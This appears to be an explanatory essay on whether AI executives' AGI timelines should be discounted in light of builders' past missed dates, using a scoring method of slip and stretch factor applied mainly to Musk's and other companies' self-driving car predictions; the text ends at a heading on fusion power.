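# What builders' missed dates for self-driving cars, fusion and early AI say about AI executives' timelines

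## Why past technology dates are used to judge AI executives

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Nobody has settled exactly what would count, but several heads of leading AI companies have predicted when it will arrive, mostly before 2030. Other people have to decide how to act on those predictions. A ministry with a ten-year training budget, for example, would spend it differently if AGI were coming in 2028 than if it were coming in 2050. The executives see unreleased systems and internal results that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to them, but their companies also use the same predictions to raise money and recruit.

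Few of AI executives' past AGI dates have fallen due, so checking them reveals little. Critics therefore turn to technologies whose makers announced arrival dates long enough ago to be checked, usually self-driving cars, fusion power and the early decades of AI research. In all three, many dates passed unmet. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) grades old self-driving predictions as part of a case against early AGI. It argues that nobody was better placed to predict the success of self-driving than the companies and investors who had spent about $100 billion on it over a decade, yet the work kept proving harder than expected. Critics worry that the best-informed people in AI may be wrong about AGI too.

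### The terms

A *builder* is a leader of the company or programme making the technology in question. Elon Musk is a builder when he predicts a date for Tesla's self-driving cars, but would be a bystander if he predicted one for another company's fusion reactor.

A *dated claim* is a public statement that a named event, the milestone, will happen by a stated time. In 2019, Musk predicted that within a year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that needed nobody's attention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded with his own dated claim, which anyone could have checked by counting. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he recounts predicting that on 31 December 2020 there would be no Tesla taxis carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver.

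Many predictions lack either a date or a milestone. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in December 2026 that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed". That prediction has a date but no milestone. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has estimated that the company is about 80% of the way to AGI, which is a loose milestone, but the estimate has no date. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) also points out that there is no agreed scale for measuring the 80%.

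A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help predict its outcome. For a planned tram line, it might be the last thirty lines opened in cities of the same size. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* adds up the months the new line needs for digging, track-laying and testing, while one who takes the *outside view* starts from how long the other thirty took.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed this way of forecasting, also named the error it is meant to correct. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when one knows that similar tasks ran late. A student who has handed in every essay a week late, and still expects to finish the next one early, is committing it. People who make this mistake sincerely believe their estimates. The error seems to be limited to one's own work,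 because people tend to overestimate how long somebody else's task will take.

*Strategic misrepresentation* means giving a more favourable forecast than one believes to get money, approval or staff. For example, an engineer might expect a bridge to take ten years but write six in the bid because the council will only fund six. Outsiders can find this very hard to distinguish from the planning fallacy, since both produce dates that are too early.

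Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, transcribes remarks in which Hassabis said AGI should have every cognitive capability people have, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which involves training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that could run most of an insurance company unsupervised might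 be AGI by OpenAI's definition and still fail Hassabis's test.

### The dates people are giving now

Altman's date is the nearest. In interviews with TIME for Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, he said, by Infobae's account, that he expects OpenAI to have a system he would consider AGI before the end of 2026. In an October 2026 Wall Street Journal profile, carried by Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Hassabis said he expected AGI, meaning the full cognitive range of the human brain, within two to three years. According to Free Press Journal, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years off, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Forecasts from outside the companies are later. Marcus wrote in 2026 that AGI would not arrive this decade.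 In 2019 Brooks reported a survey from a book by the writer Martin Ford, in which 18 people put human-level AI at around 2099 on average; Brooks, one of the 18, had said 2200. The survey predates OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

These numbers refer to different events, but differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. Marcus shares Hassabis's definition, yet Hassabis's latest date falls inside the decade that Marcus has ruled out. Separately, Altman's claim is odd because he decides whether it came true.

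### The argument, and where people dispute it

The case for marking executives' dates down (or rather, moving them later) rests on four premises:

1. In other fields, builders' dates for major milestones usually came too early.
2. They came too early because of the planning fallacy, or because early dates were good promotion, or both.
3. AI executives face the same causes.
4. What corrects for those causes elsewhere also corrects for them in AI, so a reader should move the executives' dates later.

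Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the comparison in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which cites several promises of self-driving cars by 2020. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she attributes misplaced confidence about AI to recurring fallacies, such as treating progress in one narrow domain as progress towards general intelligence. Brooks argued in 2019 that driving is a lower bound on general intelligence, so if self-driving cars are decades away, AGI must be even further off. The journalist Timothy B. Lee began covering self-driving cars closely because he believed they were about to enter large-scale commercial use. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (January 2025), he wrote that the mood of the AI industry felt a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018. By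 contrast, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had lost about a dozen bets on how soon driverless taxis would spread, concluded in *self driving car bets* (2023) that the episode justified only a small change to his expectations about AI.

Brooks's argument differs from the one in the list. It is about whether driving or AGI is the harder problem, so it would hold even if every builder were perfectly candid and calibrated. The four premises are about the people making predictions, and someone can accept them while thinking that driving is a poor guide to how hard AGI will be.

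Christiano disputes the claim that builders' dates came too early. When he offered even odds in 2016 that driverless ride-hailing would reach ten American cities by July 2023, almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. As far as he could see, the wild optimism that people remember came from company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. If he is right, the familiar list of missed dates is a list of the most publicized predictions. But AI executives' timelines are also public statements by prominent builders, so earlier statements of that kind may be the right record to compare them with, whatever the engineers privately thought. Christiano's evidence is also only a handful of conversations, recalled seven years later. Still, it shows that evidence of overly optimistic announcements doesn't automatically mean insiders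 were too optimistic.

People who agree that the dates were too early disagree about why, and the reason affects what a reader should do. If the cause was the planning fallacy, the builder believed the date and would have given the same wrong estimate in private, so a reader can correct for it only by taking the outside view, which means checking how long similar projects took. If the cause was promotion, the builder's private estimate was better than the public one, and a reader can learn more from who was in the audience and what the speaker wanted from them. Most cases are probably a mixture, and a missed date alone isn't enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

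The same causes may not apply to AI executives. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Altman's claim fits, because it is about what OpenAI will have. Hassabis forecasts that AGI will exist but doesn't say who will build it, and an error people make about their own projects may not carry over to a forecast for a whole field.

Evidence of promotion is easier to find. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer told Hassabis that Altman wished everyone would agree the field had already "whooshed by" AGI. "I'm sure he does wish that", Hassabis replied, according to the transcript that Marcus printed, and he objected to turning AGI into a marketing term. But Hassabis has motives too. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously, according to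 Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He was talking about his tone and did not say that he had shaded a date, but wanting people to take AI seriously also favours earlier dates, and that motive has nothing to do with raising money.

The hardest dispute is over the last premise, that a correction learned from cars and reactors fits AI. Part of it is about how building AGI differs from building a car or a power plant, and part is about the AI industry's own recent record, which looks rather different. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Superforecasters, the people with the best record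 at predicting geopolitical events, did worst because they expected too little progress. On those figures, the time an executive gives in a short-range forecast would need to be multiplied by up to three, and a superforecaster's date might need moving earlier. Todd is hardly neutral, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A claim about the next six months is also much easier to get right than a claim about AGI.

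Hassabis's dates for AGI have been getting earlier, whereas Musk's dates for self-driving cars kept moving back, always a year or two away. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. Within a few months he was saying 2030, give or take a year, and by October he was saying two to three years. The middle of his range moved about four years earlier in nine months. (Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.) His October forecast could still prove less accurate than his January one. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, predicted in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis saying of that prediction on a podcast, "I think we're pretty much on track". That doesn't quite fit his Davos range, which started in 2031. Legg's twenty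 years end in 2030, so his prediction can't be judged until then.

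## How to score a dated claim

Whether a builder missed a date, and by how much, depends partly on who scores the claim. One careful reader could mark Musk's January 2025 promise about Austin as kept on time, while another could mark it as taking more than twice as long as he allowed. Recording every claim the same way shows where such disagreements come from, though it won't settle them.

### What to write down

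A scorer should fill in everything on this list before looking up what happened.

1. Copy the exact words. The headline of Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, leaves out that Musk said "approximately", that he expected regulators to need another year, and that he only meant a car less likely to crash than a person.
2. Note the date on which the builder spoke, since the clock starts there.
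3. State the milestone as an event that a stranger could check.
4. Fix the deadline. Where the wording is loose, take the end of the period, so that "in June" means 30 June. This favours the speaker slightly.
5. Note how confident the speaker sounded. In November 2026 Musk wrote that trials of owners' cars in Tesla's taxi service "may start" the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'Coming Soon'* (2026). Nothing that happens in December could prove that wrong, so nobody can score it.
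6. Note any condition, and check later whether the builder did its part. In January 2025 Musk expected Teslas to drive unsupervised, meaning with nobody watching the road, in almost every market that year, limited only by regulation. He said he was confident about California. A year later Tesla had yet to apply for the state's permit to test without safety drivers, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). Nobody can blame a regulator for sitting on an application that it never received.
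7. Decide whether the statement was a goal or a forecast. Steiner (2025), in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*, printed the transcript of an earnings call on which Musk gave both at once. Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that year. He said it probably wouldn't hit that number, but he thought it would make several thousand. Only the several thousand was a forecast.

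The scorer then chooses from four marks for the outcome. A claim is *met* if the milestone arrived by the deadline as worded, and *met in a weaker form* if something like it arrived in time but lacked part of what the speaker described. It is *late* if the full milestone came after the deadline, and *open* if it hasn't come yet. If a weaker version arrives on time and the full one later, the claim gets both marks and the scorer records both dates.

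News reports can be imprecise about outcomes too. The Indian Express' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab for personal use* describes the taxi service that Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025 as unsupervised, although every car then carried a Tesla employee.

### Slip and stretch factor

Two numbers measure lateness:

slip = date reached − date claimed

stretch factor = (date reached − date spoken) ÷ (date claimed − date spoken)

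Suppose in January 2010 a company promised a bridge by January 2012, and the bridge opened in January 2016. The slip is four years. The company allowed itself two years and took six, so the stretch factor is 3. If it had allowed itself twenty years and taken twenty-four, the slip would still be four years but the stretch factor would be 1.2.

Readers can use the stretch factor to compare a two-year promise with a twenty-year one, and can apply it to a new date by multiplying. It is misleading for very short promises, though. A plumber who says "tomorrow" and comes in a week scores 7, which is worse than the bridge, but few people would call the plumber the less reliable forecaster. For claims of a few months, it helps to report the slip as well.

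### Claims that are still open

The stretch factor of an open claim isn't known yet, but we can calculate a minimum. If a builder allowed two years and ten have passed, the factor must be more than 5, and that minimum rises every day until the milestone arrives. Statisticians call such data censored. Medical trials also produce censored data when some patients are still alive at the end, since researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

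It is tempting to leave these claims out because they have no final score, but that makes builders look more punctual than they were. Imagine four companies that each promised something ten years ago and allowed two years. Three of them delivered, after two, four and six years, for stretch factors of 1, 2 and 3. The other still hasn't. Dropping it gives an average of 2. Entering it at its current minimum of 5 gives an average of 2.75, which is still too low, because the company hasn't finished being late. The median is safer here: it is 2.5 however long the last company takes, because that company's factor will be above 3 in any case. (Once half the claims in a record are open, even the median is only a minimum.)

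The opposite mistake is to count every open claim as a failure. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast for AGI is two months old and has a minimum stretch factor of about 0.07, which is no evidence against him. An open claim starts to count against its maker only when its minimum stretch factor passes 1.

### Musk's December 2015 claim

In an interview that Fortune published on 21 December 2015, Musk told Korosec, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years". That makes the deadline December 2017. The statement was a forecast, and he sounded sure of it, calling the problem much easier than people thought.

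The milestone is harder to define. Musk was talking about what the technology could do, and he expected cars to run for a while in "shadow mode", with the software recording what it would have done while a person drove. Outsiders can't observe that capability, but they can see when the company removes the human, so a scorer has to choose an event like that as a proxy.

One candidate is the day Tesla first carried members of the public with no employee in the car. Bloomberg News reported that this happened in Austin on 22 January 2026, in what Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" vehicles. Musk had predicted it would take 2 years and it took 10.1, a slip of just over 8 years and a stretch factor of 5.0.

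Even that is generous to Musk, because a few cars in one city fall well short of the goal Korosec described, a car that can drive itself on any road. Musk had also required the car to be safer than a person. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, cites Fortune's earlier count of 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for the Austin fleet, about eight times the average rate for American drivers. The true gap is probably smaller because people don't report all their minor crashes, but the figures don't support a claim that the cars were safer.

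A stricter candidate, and probably the one most buyers had in mind, is that an owner can go to sleep in their own Tesla and wake up at the destination. That claim is still open, since Osmonbekov reported in late November 2026 that the software in customers' cars requires a driver to watch the road. By early December nearly eleven years had passed, so the stretch factor is above 5.4. Tesla's latest date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that it would apply only where the company's taxis already operate. If Tesla delivers at the end of that quarter, the factor will be about 5.8, though that would be for a weaker form of the milestone.

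A weaker form of the 2015 claim could come true sooner. Levin reported on 3 December, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, that Tesla planned to sell the public a handful of its two-seaters without steering wheels by the end of the month. They would work only inside fixed zones, and Musk said the software wasn't finished. People could reasonably disagree about whether the 2015 claim is met when an owner first falls asleep in one or only when the car can leave its zone.

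Musk's remark about regulators also affects the score. If the milestone is a car that people can legally use, his forecast was three years in total, and the Austin rides score 3.4 instead of 5.0.

### Musk's January 2025 claim

On the earnings call of 29 January 2025, Musk said that his team felt confident of launching "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving in Austin in June". He had already said that it would be a paid service. This claim is much better to score than the one from 2015 because it names a city and a month and has no condition about regulators. Musk joked that people saw him as the boy who cried wolf, but insisted that this time there really was a wolf.

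Tesla opened the service on 22 June, eight days before the deadline, and charged a flat $4.20. But the company was monitoring the cars remotely and had put a person in the passenger seat, according to Fortune (2025). That is a claim met in a weaker form. Rides without the monitor began on 22 January 2026, which was 358 days after a promise that had allowed 152, so the full claim was late with a stretch factor of 2.4 and a slip of nearly seven months. (Counting from 1 June instead of 30 June would raise the factor to 2.9, which shows how sensitive short claims are.)

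Musk had told investors to expect a paid service, and delivering one car without a driver doesn't meet that claim. His defenders can point to another sentence from the call, in which he said there would be Teslas "in the wild with no one in them" in Austin in June. By his account, a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer's home at the end of that month with nobody aboard, so he was on time by that sentence alone.

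| Claim | Milestone chosen | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Public rides with no employee aboard | January 2026 | 5.0 |
| December 2015 | The same, allowing a year for regulators | January 2026 | 3.4 |
| December 2015 | Owner can sleep in their own car | Open | Above 5.4 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin, monitor aboard | June 2025 | 0.9 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin, no monitor | January 2026 | 2.4 |

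Critics will be drawn to the highest numbers in the table and admirers to the lowest. A scorer can best guard against this by choosing the milestone from the speaker's words alone, before checking the outcome, and publishing the alternatives when the words allow more than one. The January 2025 claim scores 2.4 under that rule, because "unsupervised" can't cover a car with a supervisor in it. The 2015 claim is harder to score. Musk said "complete", which favours leaving it open, but closing it in January 2026 gives a factor of about 5, so both readings lead to nearly the same judgement of him.

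### The remaining-time test

A stretch factor can be calculated only once there is an outcome, or at least a deadline that has passed. If a speaker has dated the same milestone several times, we can test the forecasts earlier by plotting the number of years the speaker said remained against the year of each forecast. Someone who says "five years" in 2020 and keeps to that date will say "four" in 2021 and "three" in 2022, so the line falls by one year each year. If the speaker says "five years" every time, the predicted date is receding and the line stays flat.

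Most real lines would fall in between, and their slope gives a rough stretch factor. Suppose a speaker first says a milestone is four years away, and the estimate drops by only half a year for each year that passes. At that pace it takes eight years to reach zero, twice the original estimate, so the stretch factor is 2. In general, the stretch factor is 1 divided by the yearly drop, and a flat line means the milestone never comes. This assumes that the pace stays steady, which it often won't.

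Musk described something similar himself. Speaking at Stanford in October 2015, he suggested that one could gauge the acceleration of AI by whether predictions move further out or closer in each year, as Electrek (2015) reported. His own estimates from those years look like this:

| When he spoke | Years he said remained | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2014 | 5 to 6 | Late 2019 to late 2020 |
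| October 2015 | About 3 | Late 2018 |
| December 2015 | About 2 | Late 2017 |
| June 2016 | Under 2 | Before mid-2018 |
| Spring 2017 | About 2 | Spring 2019 |

Between 2014 and the end of 2015, the remaining time fell by three or four years while the calendar moved by fifteen months. By Musk's own measure, progress was accelerating. Then the remaining time levelled off. The June 2016 entry is ambiguous because Fortune (2016) reported that he had repeated his two-year timeline, but his words were "less than two years", and if he meant eighteen months, the date hadn't moved. The date had clearly moved by spring 2017, when he told a TED audience that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In October 2026, Tesla's date was still five to eight months away. The two-year wait had shortened by only about a year and a half in nearly eleven years, and the new date was for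 a smaller achievement.

A steep fall in the line shows that a speaker has become more optimistic, and it can come just before a long stall. Hassabis's line dropped by about five years between January and October 2026, and it now looks like Musk's did in 2015. He may have good reasons, since AI did advance quickly in those months, but the shape of the line can't distinguish a real acceleration from a burst of enthusiasm. His next few estimates will be more informative. If the October forecast holds, he should be saying one to two years in October 2027, and if he is still saying two to three, the line has started to flatten.

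## Dates given for self-driving cars, and what arrived

People in at least fifteen American cities can now pay for a ride in a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Most companies building self-driving cars gave dates that were years too early, and several of those companies never delivered the cars.

"Self-driving" can mean different things, so engineers use a scale from SAE International, a professional body that sets vehicle standards. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 car handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over within set limits, such as one part of a city. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. The software in customers' Teslas is Level 2, and driverless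 taxis are Level 4. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which is roughly what Musk promised for years.

### Musk's claims from 2013 to 2026

Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 public claims giving dates for some form of self-driving. The table below lists ten that span the whole period, including some whose dates he met. It omits the claims of December 2015 and January 2025, which have already been scored.

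| When and where | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013, press interview | Teslas can do 90% of miles driven | 2016 | Missed |
| October 2014, press interview | Teslas are 90% capable of driving on autopilot, certainly on highways | 2015 | Met in a weaker form: highways only, driver watching |
| October 2016, press call | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | End of 2017 | Missed |
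| April 2019, Tesla investor day | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020, message to a Shanghai conference | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | Missed |
| May 2023, CNBC interview | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024, Cybercab unveiling | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Missed: taxis in Texas three weeks late, California still open |
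| June 2025, post on X | A car drives itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Met |
| July 2025, earnings call | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026, earnings call | Production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, begins | April 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |

Musk met three of the 37 deadlines and met another three in a weaker form. He missed 28, and the remaining three fall due on 31 December 2026. The three he fully met were easier than the rest. Two were for starting to build the Cybercab, and the third required one car to make one trip.

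The 28 misses weren't 28 separate mistakes. From 2019 to 2023 Musk mostly made the same claim again each time it failed, so a fairer description is that he was wrong about one thing for a long time and didn't adjust enough. He knew about the pattern. "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time", he said in July 2023, while predicting that Tesla's software would be better than a human driver by December. (When investors sued over such statements, a judge treated them as vague corporate optimism.)

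The remaining-time test gives a similar result. By 2017 the wait Musk predicted had levelled off at about two years. In ten statements between November 2018 and July 2025, he gave a date for cars that could drive without supervision. If each deadline is the end of the year he named, the median predicted wait was about eight months. The wait was six months in July 2020 and five in July 2025.

Despite the flat line, rides without a monitor began in January 2026, partly because the milestone had been narrowed to a few taxis in one city. The test also works badly on very short forecasts, because a forecast of eight months can't shrink by a year when a year passes. For these, it is better to count how often the speaker missed a date and gave a new one.

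### Other companies' dates

Musk's rivals were early too. This table scores seven of their claims, counting the open ones up to early December 2026.

| Builder | Claim | Deadline | Reached | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | September 2017 | October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Self-driving technology on sale in several models | End of 2020 | Open | Above 1.8 |
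| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars with no steering wheel | End of 2021 | Open | Above 1.9 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | September 2021 | Open | Above 2.0 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities | End of 2019 | June 2022 | 2.2 |
| John Krafcik, Waymo, May 2018 | Driverless service in Phoenix | End of 2018 | October 2020 | 3.7 |
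| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber, January 2018 | Self-driving cars in regular service | July 2019 | October 2023, using Waymo's cars | 3.8 |

Because three claims are still open, the median is somewhere between 2.0 and 3.8. Musk's 2015 claim scored about 5, or 3.4 with his allowance for regulators. He was less accurate than most of his rivals but wrong in the same direction. These seven dates are among the best known in the industry, and less well-known ones might score better.

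Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has a record surprisingly like Tesla's. Krafcik announced a driverless service for Phoenix in 2018, and Waymo opened one that December with an employee behind the wheel. This met a weaker form of the claim, with a stretch factor of 0.9. Some invited passengers rode without an employee in 2019, and anyone in the service area could do so from October 2020. Tesla's June 2025 launch in Austin, with a monitor aboard, also had a stretch factor of 0.9. The factor of 2.4 for removing the monitor is based on when the first few cars ran without one. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) reported in August that the whole Austin fleet seemed to have stopped using monitors. Using that date instead gives a stretch factor of 3.7, the same as Waymo's.

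General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would run robotaxis at scale within two years. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in June 2022, with about 30 cars that worked only at night, so the stretch factor of 2.2 is for a much smaller service than GM had described. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. The stretch factor doesn't reflect the shutdown, because it measures only when a milestone arrived.

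Ford invested $1 billion in a start-up, Argo AI, to write the software for Fields's cars. In April 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, admitted that Ford had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Argo's cars carried Lyft passengers in Miami from December 2021, with people at the wheel, but the company closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. The closest Nissan came was a 2019 car that steered itself on Japanese motorways while the driver watched, which is Level 2. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021.

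In March 2018, two months after Khosrowshahi's forecast, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In 2016, Uber had internally projected 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019, according to documents from its lawsuit with Waymo. This projection is some evidence that builders weren't privately holding more realistic dates than the ones they announced, although an internal plan can also be meant to win a budget. Uber's current target is 700 robotaxis by the end of 2026, supplied by other companies, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

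Some statements that look like missed forecasts can't be scored. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told a TED audience in 2015 that his elder son, then 11, would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. This was a goal rather than a forecast. In 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy "up to" 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a "potential" million trips a day. With those qualifiers, the claim couldn't be proved wrong. InsideEVs now lists 20,000 cars as Waymo's plan for the end of 2027.

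Several of these dates would have been good forecasts if they had been about the industry instead of the speaker's own company. A 2016 prediction that at least one company would run a commercial driverless taxi service by 2021 would have been right, with more than a year to spare. Ford made nearly that prediction about itself and was wrong. Christiano, by contrast, bet on how widely driverless taxis would spread, and lost.

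### What is on the road at the end of 2026

Waymo is far ahead. It operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and InsideEVs reports that it provides over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week. That figure comes from the company, but much of it can be checked. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Those cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, so the business is less efficient than it looks from the ride count.

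Waymo may also miss its target for 2026. In February it was serving six metropolitan areas, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that it planned to add more than 20 cities that year. By November it had added about nine. Waymo could still claim to have met the target if it counts cities where it is only testing.

Tesla runs unsupervised taxis in eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas and three in Florida, most of which it opened this year. In January it planned to add seven cities by the end of June, but opened only two, Dallas and Houston. In the San Francisco area it still puts a safety driver in every car because it doesn't want to share its data with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*.

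Texas keeps a public register of vehicles that may operate without a driver. It listed 42 Teslas when it became public in late May, as Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reports, and 811 on 21 October. By 17 November it listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Teslarati, which covers Tesla enthusiastically, notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites an independent tracker that puts Tesla's whole fleet at just over 1,300. On either count, Tesla has fewer than two robotaxis for every thousand Musk promised for 2020. But its fleet has grown thirtyfold in six months, which is a reason not to extrapolate from the years when it had none.

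Three of Musk's claims fall due at the end of December:

- In January 2026 he expected fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States, including dozens of major cities, if regulators approved. Tesla would need to at least triple its eight areas within weeks.
- In April 2025 he predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving fully autonomously in the second half of 2026. The number is in the low thousands at most.
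- In July 2025 he said, "confidently", that owners would be able to add their cars to the taxi fleet in 2026. Tesla now expects some to join in 2027, according to News' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026), though the trial that may start in December could meet this claim in a weaker form.

If all three fail, Musk will have missed 31 of 37. Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that before the Austin launch he contrasted Waymo's city-by-city approach with Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere". By July 2026 the rollout was going slowly, and he and his executives were explaining to analysts what it takes to open in each city.

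### From one good drive to an empty driver's seat

In a demonstration, a car has to succeed only once, and its engineers can keep trying until it does. In 2010 Google's cars completed ten difficult 100-mile routes without a person touching the controls. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in a Google car with nobody else aboard. The company first offered driverless rides to the public five years later. A service can run without drivers only if failures are so rare that nobody needs to be there to catch them.

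A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average has about a 90% chance of finishing a 100-mile demonstration without one, and spectators would reasonably think it was almost ready. Over a typical year of 13,000 miles, it would make about 13 such mistakes. If one in ten injured somebody because nobody was there to brake, the car would cause an injury every 10,000 miles. Human drivers do much better. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's estimate that people driving in the areas where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000.

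The car therefore has to become about 27 times safer to match them. That takes nearly five years if its engineers halve the rate of mistakes every year, and more than nine if they halve it every two years. A builder who judges by the demonstration might promise this in one or two years. These rates are invented, but they show how a car that looks 90% finished can have most of the work ahead of it.

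Measuring the failure rate is slow too. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, then

chance of no crash in n miles = e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that a car's true rate is below r, a tester needs enough crash-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

| What the car must be shown to do better than people on | Human rate | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars at 25 mph, day and night |
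|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 13 days |
| Deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 12.5 years |

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, published the figures for deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, but companies keep updating their software, and it is debatable how much of the earlier record still counts after a big update.

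Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Human drivers, at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, would have had about 12 injury crashes over that distance, and would almost never have had none by luck. If Tesla's count is complete, this is good evidence that its taxis injure people less often than those drivers would. But the taxis keep mostly to slow streets, where human drivers would also do better than average. Tesla has also driven too few miles to tell whether it is as safe as Waymo, which has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by its own count. A fleet with Waymo's rate would have roughly a one in eight chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury. Tesla has driven about 1% of the distance needed to judge its death rate.

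Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, which is only just enough to start judging its record on deaths. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in November California barred it from running driverless cars on freeways, calling them an immediate danger to public safety, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other state. *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (dpa-AFX, 2026) describes the incidents that led to the ban, in which three cars drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to get past two police cars that were slowing traffic. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week will regularly encounter both situations, even though most passengers never will.

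## Dates given for fusion power, and what arrived

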